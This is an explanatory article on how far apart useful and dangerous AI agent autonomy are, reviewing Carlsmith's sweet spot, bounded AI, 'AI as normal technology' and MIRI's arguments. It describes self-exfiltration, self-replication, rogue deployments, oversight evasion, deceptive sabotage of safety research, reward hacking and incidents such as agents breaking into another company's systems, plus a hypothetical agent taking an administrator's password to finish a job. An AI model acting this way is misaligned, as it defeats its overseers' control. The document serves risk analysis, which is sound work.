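# How Wide the Capability Window Is Between Usefully and Dangerously Autonomous AI

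## What counts as useful and as dangerous autonomy

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks, using an AI model to choose each step. Companies sell agents that write programs, search the web and answer customers, and an agent is worth more the longer it can work unsupervised. But an agent skilled enough to work alone for a day or a week may also be skilled enough to escape its developer's control, or to do serious damage for a malicious user. Researchers disagree about how far apart the skill needed for useful work and the skill that makes an agent dangerous are, and about whether the danger would emerge gradually or suddenly.

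### Models, weights and agents

A model is a neural network, which *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes as a very large set of numbers, billions or trillions of them. These numbers are called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network scores well at some task, such as predicting text. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour by hand, so developers cannot fully predict it. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough of the right chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, points out that nobody can recall such an "open-weight" model after its release and that users can remove its built-in protections more easily.

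Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The code that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. Better scaffolding can make the same model much more capable, so testers care about elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A test with poor elicitation underestimates the model's capabilities.

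### Useful autonomy

People call an agent autonomous when it is able to work alone, but also when it is allowed to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and ranks it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A developer can require approval for every action a highly capable model takes, or let a weak model act without approval. The stakes change once the agent acts for itself. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses a similar scale, in which a failure at the second level is bad advice that a person may ignore, while a failure at the third is an unwanted action.

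From here on, useful autonomy means an agent's ability to finish valuable multi-step work without a person steering each step. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a suite of tasks that human experts have also attempted while being timed. The blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one of the longer tasks, which is to speed up a Python program by moving work onto a graphics processor. It takes a specialist about eight hours. To give the user a finished program without help along the way, an agent has to find the slow parts of the code, rewrite them for a different kind of chip, check that the results have not changed, and try again if they have.

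Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used such tasks to derive the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the best agents' horizon doubles. A 50% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The point at which an agent becomes useful varies with how serious a mistake would be and how easily the user can spot one.

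### Dangerous autonomy

Dangerous autonomy is the ability to escape human control, or to carry out serious harm, with little or no human help. The standard example is an agent that keeps copies of itself running against its developer's wishes. It would first have to get its own weights past the developer's security, which researchers call self-exfiltration. To get computers to run on, it would then need money, stolen access or an account with a cloud provider that checks its customers' identity. It would also have to install the copies, keep them working and replace any that someone shut down. Setting up and sustaining copies this way is called self-replication.

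An agent could also escape control without its weights leaving the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which can happen on the developer's own machines. After examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged that the agents inside those companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. Danger is therefore also a matter of degree, since a few rogue agents that an engineer can find and switch off would be alarming but still far from serious harm.

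### Misuse and loss of control

AI agents can do harm by two routes. In misuse, a person wants the harm and uses the agent to cause it. In loss of control, the agent acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports on a US Senate hearing in September 2026 that dealt with a case of each kind. An attacker had used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation during a cybersecurity test. The routes can also merge. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems ought to be free of it.

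The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This excludes the everyday case of a model doing something its user did not intend. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, where systems work against oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over so many decisions that their oversight becomes meaningless. The active kind is the one relevant to dangerous autonomy. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome of it, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

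*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) counts milder cases as loss of control too. It grades cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop, from "deviation" (neither severe nor lasting) through "bounded" loss of control (severe, but people can stop it) to "strict" loss of control (severe and hard to stop). An agent that breaks into another company's servers is at least a deviation. Only the strict degree matches the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI has already "escaped control" arises because people mean different degrees.

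Bengio and colleagues list the abilities an AI system would probably need, but stress that experts do not agree on the exact combination or level.

| Ability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans, delegating, using many tools, reaching goals in spite of obstacles |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others, including about the system's own aims and actions |
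| Theory of mind | Inferring what people believe and intend, and predicting how they will reason |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its surroundings, such as the fact that it is under test |
| Oversight evasion | Getting around monitoring, or switching it off |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to do or believe something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself |

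Employers would pay for several of these abilities. A project manager plans and delegates, a salesperson persuades, and an engineer who keeps a website running starts new copies of a program when old ones fail. Deception and oversight evasion have fewer legitimate uses. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratory settings but could not combine them in sequence over long periods in the real world. METR's finding about small rogue deployments came a few months later and is noticeably more worrying.

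### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues name two conditions for loss of control besides an agent's capabilities: a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the agent the chance. METR sorts its evidence similarly, under means, motive and opportunity.

Propensity is how likely a model is to use a capability unasked. A model may have a harmful propensity because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Alignment would be enough to keep an AI system under control. But Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that it is not strictly necessary, because strong enough safety measures might also contain a misaligned system.

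Opportunity covers what the agent can reach and what stands in its way. Bengio and colleagues break the environment down into the importance of the systems the agent interacts with, the resources and channels open to it, and the actions it is authorised to take. An agent with access to cloud computing could create new machines for copies of itself, while a customer-service chatbot running on the same model could not. Opportunity also depends on safeguards, which include access limits, monitoring, security, and the defences of society at large. In Monterrey the AI system rapidly tried thousands of password combinations and failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

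Misuse fits the same scheme, except that a person supplies the motive. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests then works as a safeguard, but people can remove it if the weights are public.

Capability and opportunity are not fully independent. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) also divides the risk into three parts, but where Bengio and colleagues list the environment, it lists monitoring evasion, which is something the model does. Safeguards that stay the same therefore become less effective as agents improve, and a monitoring system that stops this year's agent may not stop next year's.

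### The capability window

The capability window is the range of capability in which an AI agent is useful with little supervision but not yet able to cause serious harm, given the safeguards in place. The closest idea in the literature is the "sweet spot" in Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety*, where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity, given our countermeasures. The sweet spot requires more than ordinary usefulness, and its upper limit is a far worse outcome than serious harm. An agent could therefore be too capable for the capability window but still be in the sweet spot.

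Let *U* be the capability at which an agent becomes useful and *D(S)* the capability at which it becomes dangerous despite safeguards *S*. The width of the window is *D(S)* − *U*. Better safeguards raise *D* and widen the window without any change to the model. The formula omits propensity because an agent inside the window cannot do serious harm, whatever its inclinations. Once an agent's capability passes *D(S)*, people depend on the agent and its users to behave well.

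The window could have several shapes. Danger might rise gradually, starting well above the level at which agents become useful, with small, containable incidents long before any large one. Or there might be a sharp threshold, with agents almost harmless until they gain the last ability they need to survive on their own. Self-replication is a natural candidate for such a threshold, since an agent that can do every step but one cannot replicate itself.

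The remaining possibility is an overlap, in which some dangerous abilities arrive before some useful ones. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning strong on some hard tasks and weak on easier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR found models still improving exponentially on some tasks but weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. An agent like this might be expert at breaking into computers and still be a poor research colleague. *U* and *D* would then no longer lie on a single scale, and the window could be open for one kind of work but already shut for another.

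How wide the window is and how sharply danger rises are separate questions. The width is how far beyond the point of usefulness danger begins. If the window is wide and the rise is sharp, agents can stay safe for years and then become dangerous with almost no warning. Danger can also begin as soon as agents become useful but rise gradually, which at least lets people see it growing. A narrow window with a sharp rise is the difficult case, because danger follows soon after usefulness and with little warning.

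The width of the window can be measured in capability or in calendar time. Suppose, for illustration, that agents become useful when they can do one-day tasks and dangerous when they can do sixteen-day tasks. The gap is a factor of 16, or four doublings. The window lasts 28 months if task length doubles every seven months, but only 16 months if it doubles every four. Faster progress therefore leaves less time to prepare, even if the gap in capability is the same.

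That distance is hard to quantify. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. If Lewis is right, test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, and a window that looks wide on one scale may look narrow on another. Measuring the window in months at least gives it equal units.

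### What the available tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as getting past a cloud provider's identity checks. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it, or with one model than with another. An agent benchmark measures how many of a fixed set of tasks an agent can complete by itself. Developers use such results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards or to stopping.

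To measure the window, a researcher would need to place the thresholds for useful and dangerous autonomy on the same scale, with real safeguards in force. Agent benchmarks mainly measure useful autonomy, and even there their coverage of long tasks is limited. For example, most of the tasks used to estimate METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Uplift studies test people working with AI, so they are more informative about misuse than about what an agent could do alone. Dangerous-capability evaluations come closest to measuring the dangerous threshold, but they usually test one ability at a time in a mock environment.

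Uuk and colleagues examined 19 such studies, covering models released up to mid-2025, and judged that the evidence made loss of control "weakly plausible". They used the phrase to rate the quality of the evidence, not to say that the probability was low. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its findings would hold in real deployment. That may never change for the most dangerous abilities, because a realistic test would mean releasing an agent on the open internet and seeing whether anyone could shut it down.

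## Reasons to expect a wide window

Because realistic tests are ruled out, the case for a wide window rests largely on argument. Some writers look for a range of capability in which AI systems can do very valuable work but lack the skills to escape or take power. Joe Carlsmith's "sweet spot" and the "Goldilocks zone" both describe such a range. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that capability alone determines little about the harm an agent can do, which depends on what people let it access and how well they defend everything else. In the formula *D(S)* − *U*, they expect good safeguards *S* to keep *D* far away even as models improve.

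### The sweet spot

Carlsmith wants people to use AI labour to make AI safer, for example on alignment research. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity. The lower limit assumes that people can get this useful work out of the systems. The upper limit is the point at which the systems gain a non-trivial chance of taking over, given the countermeasures in place.

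As with the capability window, neither limit depends on the AI's goals. Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to. This zone is worse when the systems have many easy routes to power, or when a few of them could succeed without much coordination.

Countermeasures raise the upper limit of the sweet spot, just as safeguards raise *D*. An agent trying to copy itself to outside computers will find fewer to break into if engineers have used AI to prove that critical software is secure, and monitoring systems may detect the copies it does start. Carlsmith also suggests tools that detect manipulation, as well as cheap diagnostics and better disease surveillance to defend against biological attacks.

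Carlsmith hopes that this process will become an AI safety feedback loop, in which AI labour improves alignment methods and defences, which lets people safely use a more capable AI, whose labour improves the defences further. Suppose that agents able to do one-week tasks help engineers secure their networks against agents able to do two-week tasks. Developers could then use the stronger agents to prepare for agents that can do four-week tasks. The safety loop competes with a capabilities feedback loop, in which AI labour speeds up the building of more capable AI. The sweet spot lasts only if the safety loop keeps up, or if developers hold back until it does.

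All of this assumes that AI becomes very useful for safety before it can take over. Some people hold what Carlsmith calls a "no sweet spot view", that any AI able to transform how humanity handles the problem would already be able to disempower humanity, and might have gained that ability even earlier. Carlsmith does not refute this view, but points out that useful jobs differ in difficulty. AI might be good enough to help rivals negotiate and verify agreements before it is good enough for alignment research. Countermeasures can also postpone the danger.

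People also have to get good work out of the systems. An AI might do poor safety research that nobody recognises as poor, or deliberately sabotage safety research while working well on everything else. Either problem would raise the capability level at which AI becomes useful for safety, which would narrow the sweet spot. Carlsmith considers both problems serious but thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it.

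Another worry is that AI may automate capabilities research much earlier than safety research, in which case developers could pass through the sweet spot too quickly to benefit from it. Slowing development would give them more time, but Carlsmith concedes that it would also stall the safety loop, which relies on increasingly capable AI.

One commenter on the essay objected to treating the safe limit as a single level. The commenter argued that the most capable AI a company could run safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than the one it can run safely in practice, given its actual staff and their mistakes. Limits also differ between companies, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had named several of these complications in an earlier essay and that the simplification was a deliberate trade-off. The objection still matters for the width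 of the window, because the window's upper limit is the most capable AI that the least careful of the leading developers can run safely.

Carlsmith says it is not at all clear that people will be able to benefit from a sweet spot. His essay is better read as a description of what would make the window wide and how people could widen it than as evidence that it is wide.

### The Goldilocks zone

Carlsmith mostly treats capability as a single quantity. *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz's early-2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, instead describes a space with one dimension for each capability, such as chemistry, programming or persuasion, in which each AI system is a point. Some combinations of capabilities would let a system cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. Other combinations are enough to deliver a large share of the benefits people expect from superintelligence.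 The Goldilocks zone is the region between its floor, where those large benefits begin, and its ceiling, where the dangerous region begins.

When capability has many dimensions, the ceiling depends on the combination of abilities, so a system can be extremely good at one thing if it is poor enough at others. Suppose one AI scores 9 out of 10 for drug design and 2 for breaking into computers, and another scores 6 for both. The first would be more useful to a chemist and probably less dangerous. Mateusz expects systems in the zone to have "spiked" profiles, each useful in a few domains and not much use elsewhere. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, already fits this description. It can remove bottlenecks in biological research and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

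Mateusz sketches several bounded systems, with the abilities each would need and the abilities its developer would have to keep out.

| System | Abilities it needs | Abilities to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs | Understanding the literature, using search tools, designing experiments and correcting faults in them | Good models of human psychology and social dynamics; the computer engineering needed to copy itself |
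| Assistant built into a computer's operating system | General skill with computers | The skill to get around safety measures or exfiltrate itself |
| Software engineering agent | Writing and testing software | Self-exfiltration, self-improvement, planting hidden flaws |

The laboratory assistant is the most convincing case, since a chemist has little need to persuade people or run servers. The software engineer is the least convincing, because ordinary server work requires some of the same skills as self-replication. Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the abilities that bring the benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and says such domains are common. Programming is also one of the main things companies now sell agents to do, so the proposal works worst where agents are already most useful.

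AI models in early 2025 were good at some tasks and bad at others. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally, and OpenAI's Deep Research tool failed to add four-digit numbers. The Goldilocks zone could be empty if capabilities instead improve together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general intelligence factor. If AI works the same way, a model that is better at chemistry will also be better at hacking. Mateusz answers that human abilities can be uneven too, since conditions such as dyslexia and dyscalculia impair one ability and leave general intelligence intact.

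Those failures are nearly two years old and reveal little about today's models. They were also accidents, whereas the proposal needs developers to choose which skills their models lack. In November 2026, METR found that models are still weaker at work that calls for judgement, which suggests that their skills remain uneven. But a model that is strong with computers and weak in judgement is nearly the opposite of what Mateusz wants.

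Developers could shape a model's capability profile during training, for example by leaving politics and society out of the data for a drug-research model. They could also add filters and monitors afterwards. Mateusz concedes that filters and monitors only work on a model too weak in the relevant skills to get around them, and that scaffolding can expand a model's abilities as well as restrict them. As a backup, the people running a system near the ceiling should be able to notice harmful effects early and stop it. Mateusz acknowledges that this backup could also fail if a very capable system learned to plan without leaving a readable trace of its reasoning.

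Even if a bounded design works, people would have to choose to use it. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky proposed a related idea called Tool AI, which only answers questions and recommends actions, leaving a human to decide whether to carry them out. Critics replied that autonomous agents would be more useful and that people would therefore relax the restrictions. Bounded AI sacrifices less usefulness because it may act autonomously within its domain. A commenter on Mateusz's post doubted that this would be enough, since many groups besides the leading companies will eventually be able to build something more powerful. Mateusz answered that people's view of the risks and benefits depends on what kinds of AI are available, and that this could perhaps be changed.

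Carlsmith and Mateusz disagree about automated alignment research. Carlsmith considers it the most important job for AI in the sweet spot. Mateusz rules it out for bounded systems because people understand the field too poorly to set safe limits in it. He would allow only subtasks that humans can reliably check. Mateusz also leaves open how big the Goldilocks zone is and whether it exists.

### AI as normal technology

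Narayanan and Kapoor make the other main argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control. They do not expect AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they wrote that readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood the argument.

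**Capability is different from power.** Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. The usual worry about AI is that growing capability leads to power, and power to loss of control. Many safety researchers assume that very capable AI will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

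One objection is that a capable agent might take power without anyone granting it, by hacking computers or manipulating people. Kapoor and Narayanan originally replied that humans equipped with AI would not be far behind AI acting alone. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they single out cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously. This weakens their reply, since in this area at least, a capable agent can gain power with little human help. They also admit that they had underplayed how uneven AI progress is, and so underestimated how quickly skills could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

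**Important institutions adopt AI slowly.** The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed which patients doctors were already treating for infection. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add delays. Elsewhere, many people can adopt AI but use it for little of their work: 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took decades to make factories more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

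Organisations will usually test an AI system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. An agent's access would therefore grow more slowly than its capability.

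A deceptive AI could behave well in minor roles and cause harm once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They expect defenders to benefit because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. These advantages may not last as models improve.

Slow adoption also does nothing to restrain attackers or AI companies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. In September 2026 they wrote that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, before a model is widely deployed. The company that built an agent can give it broad access to its own computers on the first day, even though a hospital may take ten years to trust it.

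**People have many ways to control AI.** Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about control focus too much on the extremes of trusting the model's own values and having a person approve every action. Engineers in other fields use many methods in between. They give each program only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. All of these would raise *D*.

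Companies might not use the known methods for controlling AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to help, because customers would reject badly controlled AI as too error-prone. They pointed to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo prospered while its more aggressive rivals Cruise and Uber left the field. They also recognised that market forces had not made social media safer, because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's product. By September 2026 they had concluded that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They still believe that known methods would have prevented the most prominent of the year's incidents. But they no longer think that applying existing engineering knowledge is enough, and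 they expect control to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

**Defences work best outside the model.** A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more weight on email filters, secure browsers and staff training than on teaching models to refuse. These defences protect people whoever wrote the message, so they would also hinder a rogue agent.

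The writer Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but rejects this part of it. He argues that AI gains dangerous abilities its developers do not foresee, which justifies unusually strong government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such limits would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would spend those months strengthening defences. Their main precedent is automated software for finding security flaws, which has outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download it, and it became a standard tool for defenders.

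They concede that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take major websites offline, and today many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also criticize the US government for doing little to prepare. So by their own account, people have to create a wide window and have been slow to start.

**No level of capability brings sudden change.** *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, summarises one from May 2025 with the line "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". A new ability affects the world only after people have built products around it and changed how they work. Narayanan predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause abrupt change, because humans would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential and which nobody can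 specify precisely.

The most serious exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind. Narayanan doubts that it is close but thinks people could lose control once the loop is fully closed, with no human bottleneck. That comes close to accepting a threshold beyond which AI is dangerous. But the threshold depends on how much of the process people hand over as well as on what the AI can do, so in principle people can choose not to cross it.

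Narayanan and Kapoor also stress a gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they and a colleague proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. This gap has mixed effects on the width of the window. Low reliability delays useful autonomy more than some kinds of misuse, because a company cannot leave an agent unsupervised if it ruins one job in ten, while an attacker can try again after each failure. But low reliability hampers an agent that is trying to stay hidden, since a single mistake could expose it.

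The gap may also be closing. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work almost autonomously on certain tasks for very long periods.

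### What would count against each view

Carlsmith does not predict that the sweet spot exists, but any plan that relies on it depends on a testable prediction. The prediction is that AI will begin to substantially speed up alignment research and strengthen cyber defences while determined testers still find no realistic way for it to take power. Such a plan would look unpromising if agents could escape and sustain themselves before they were much help with safety, or if AI sped up capabilities research so much more than safety research that the sweet spot was too brief to use.

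The Goldilocks zone depends on developers being able to separate skills. If they can, a model trained to excel at drug design should stay poor at hacking and persuasion, even when testers give it good scaffolding and try hard to bring those skills out. Evidence that the unwanted skills grow as fast as the wanted ones would undermine the proposal. Software engineering is the toughest test, and a success there would be much stronger evidence for the proposal than another success like AlphaFold.

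Narayanan and Kapoor make the most specific predictions. One would be wrong if AI clearly beat trained teams at forecasting elections. Their prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it concerns people acting against their own interests. They do not accept small donations to charity as evidence, since people often give voluntarily. They also name the speed of AI adoption as a key indicator. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would weaken their case, as would a long period in which attackers gained more from AI than defenders.

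Kapoor and Narayanan's "continuity hypothesis" implies that small, visible failures will come well before catastrophic ones. They read the incidents of 2026 as support for it, because the agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. However, investigators can only study the agents they catch, so any that hid well would be missing from this evidence. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not establish how wide the window is.

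## Reasons to expect a narrow window or none

The best-known case against a wide window comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and especially from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They write mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, which they fear would cause human extinction. Some of their arguments also apply to ordinary agents that write software or run servers. Others count only against the more ambitious hope that people could use AI to make AI safe.

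### The same skills make an agent useful and dangerous

Soares gave the fullest version of this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Nobody can plan a large engineering project completely in advance, because software fails and early results turn out to be wrong. An agent that finishes such a project must be good at noticing obstacles, finding ways around them and returning to its original goal. Soares considers this skill general, so an agent that has it can probably also get past monitoring or an attempt to shut it down.

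Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) illustrates the same point with cars. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method of driving a red car also works on a blue one.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move a database to a new server overnight, and the agent's password expires at 2 a.m. A persistent agent might search the company's files and find an administrator's password, which would let it finish the job but also give it access to every other machine in the company. If cases like this are common in ordinary work, *U* and *D* are close together. A reviewer of Soares's post noted a similar overlap in how people describe AI. People praise an agent for finding an unexpected solution, but call it "reward hacking" when the solution earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

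Soares also argues that agents able to do long tasks will "want" things, and that what they want may differ from what their developers intended. By "want" he means that an agent keeps steering towards something whatever gets in the way, regardless of what is happening inside the agent. This is a claim about propensity, and the width of the window depends only on his claim about skills. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) combines the two claims. It argues that the machinery that could make a superintelligence dangerous is the same machinery that makes it work, so developers will not find a separate "badness" circuit to remove.

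Some evidence suggests that agents' skills rise together. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), researchers built simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability and compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three others had correlations above 0.8. The researchers called these results preliminary. The correlations suggest that adaptable agents are also good programmers, but newer models may simply be better at everything. The comparison also covered only useful work, so it cannot show whether the same traits predict skill at evading security.

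In the comments on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to Soares's use of "want". He argued that language models can already work around obstacles to a goal that a user gives them, and that the user can change the goal by changing the prompt. Arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants, which Soares's definition does not establish. Another commenter imagined an agent working on a six-month project while a person rates its actions every hour. That agent would learn to take steps that look sensible to the reviewer, much like an employee who leaves long-term planning to a manager. A defender of Soares agreed that agents with visible, controllable goals would be very safe, but doubted that goals would stay visible as developers used more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

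Christiano's objection is persuasive about loss of control but much less so about misuse, because an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal its user sets will also pursue an attacker's goal. The better reply on misuse is that good safeguards can keep even a persistent agent from getting the access and resources it needs. The shared-skills argument therefore makes it unlikely that developers can produce an excellent software agent with no dangerous skills, but it does not establish how much further the agent must improve before it can beat the safeguards.

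### No weak system is enough

Yudkowsky argues that a gap between useful and dangerous AI would not save anyone, because no AI inside the gap is strong enough to make the world safe. The argument in *AGI Ruin* has four steps:

1. Rivals catch up. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, Yudkowsky expects five others to be able to do it too.
2. A careful developer therefore achieves little by building only weak AI. A sponge is also safe, but it does not stop a careless rival.
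3. To end the danger, the careful developer must use its AI for something big enough to stop all its rivals, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal use".
4. An AI able to do that is too powerful to be "passively safe", meaning safe because it is too weak to do much harm.

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal use is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He does not recommend doing this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would need to be. In support of the fourth step, he points out that nobody has named a pivotal use for weak AI. It would have to be easy enough for a safe system but too hard for people to do already, and he sees no reason for such a task to exist. So the developer would have to run an AI that could kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent this, as the operators of a nuclear reactor rely on its design to prevent a meltdown.

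"Useful" means something much more demanding here than in the definition of the capability window. All four steps could be true even if companies safely used agents for software projects for years. If Yudkowsky is right, Carlsmith's sweet spot is empty, and even a wide capability window would only postpone the danger.

Christiano disputes the third step in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that no single act has to be pivotal, because AI can reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research and producing convincing demonstrations of the risk. Well-behaved AI systems can also take up the opportunities that a rogue AI would otherwise use to grow. Carlsmith calls this gradual approach a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Christiano expects AI to generate research ideas and find faults in them well before it can double the pace of AI research.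 He thinks people could use many of these contributions because checking an idea is usually much easier than having it.

The window may still be short on Christiano's view. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, and sees a real chance that it takes only months. He also expects companies to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time.

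Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. The blog post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) answers that developers only need agents they can trust with one-year research tasks, perhaps thousands of them working together. The developers could ask these agents to build an agent they can trust with two-year tasks, and then repeat the process.

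Each generation would have to supervise a more capable successor. The post suggests that many one-year agents could jointly grade one two-year agent. They could also test it on forecasting questions from the past while withholding the answers. A commenter objected that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. A supervisor can check whether a program's tests have been tampered with, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI makes it more trustworthy or only better at evading oversight. The author replied that people have to align only the first agent in the chain, which need not be much smarter than they are. But an unnoticed flaw in that agent could pass to every later generation.

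Some sceptics think even the first agent would be too dangerous. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), accepts that AI tools might make human alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive. He thinks a tenfold gain would require AI that can learn and make discoveries by itself, the kind he considers dangerous, so he sees using AI to solve alignment as a "chicken-and-egg error". A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argued that developers would have to stop at a system that can do research autonomously but is not yet much more competent than people, and that AI might pass through that range quickly.

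Christiano's reply shows that Yudkowsky has not ruled out a sweet spot, but it does not establish that one exists.

### The sharp left turn

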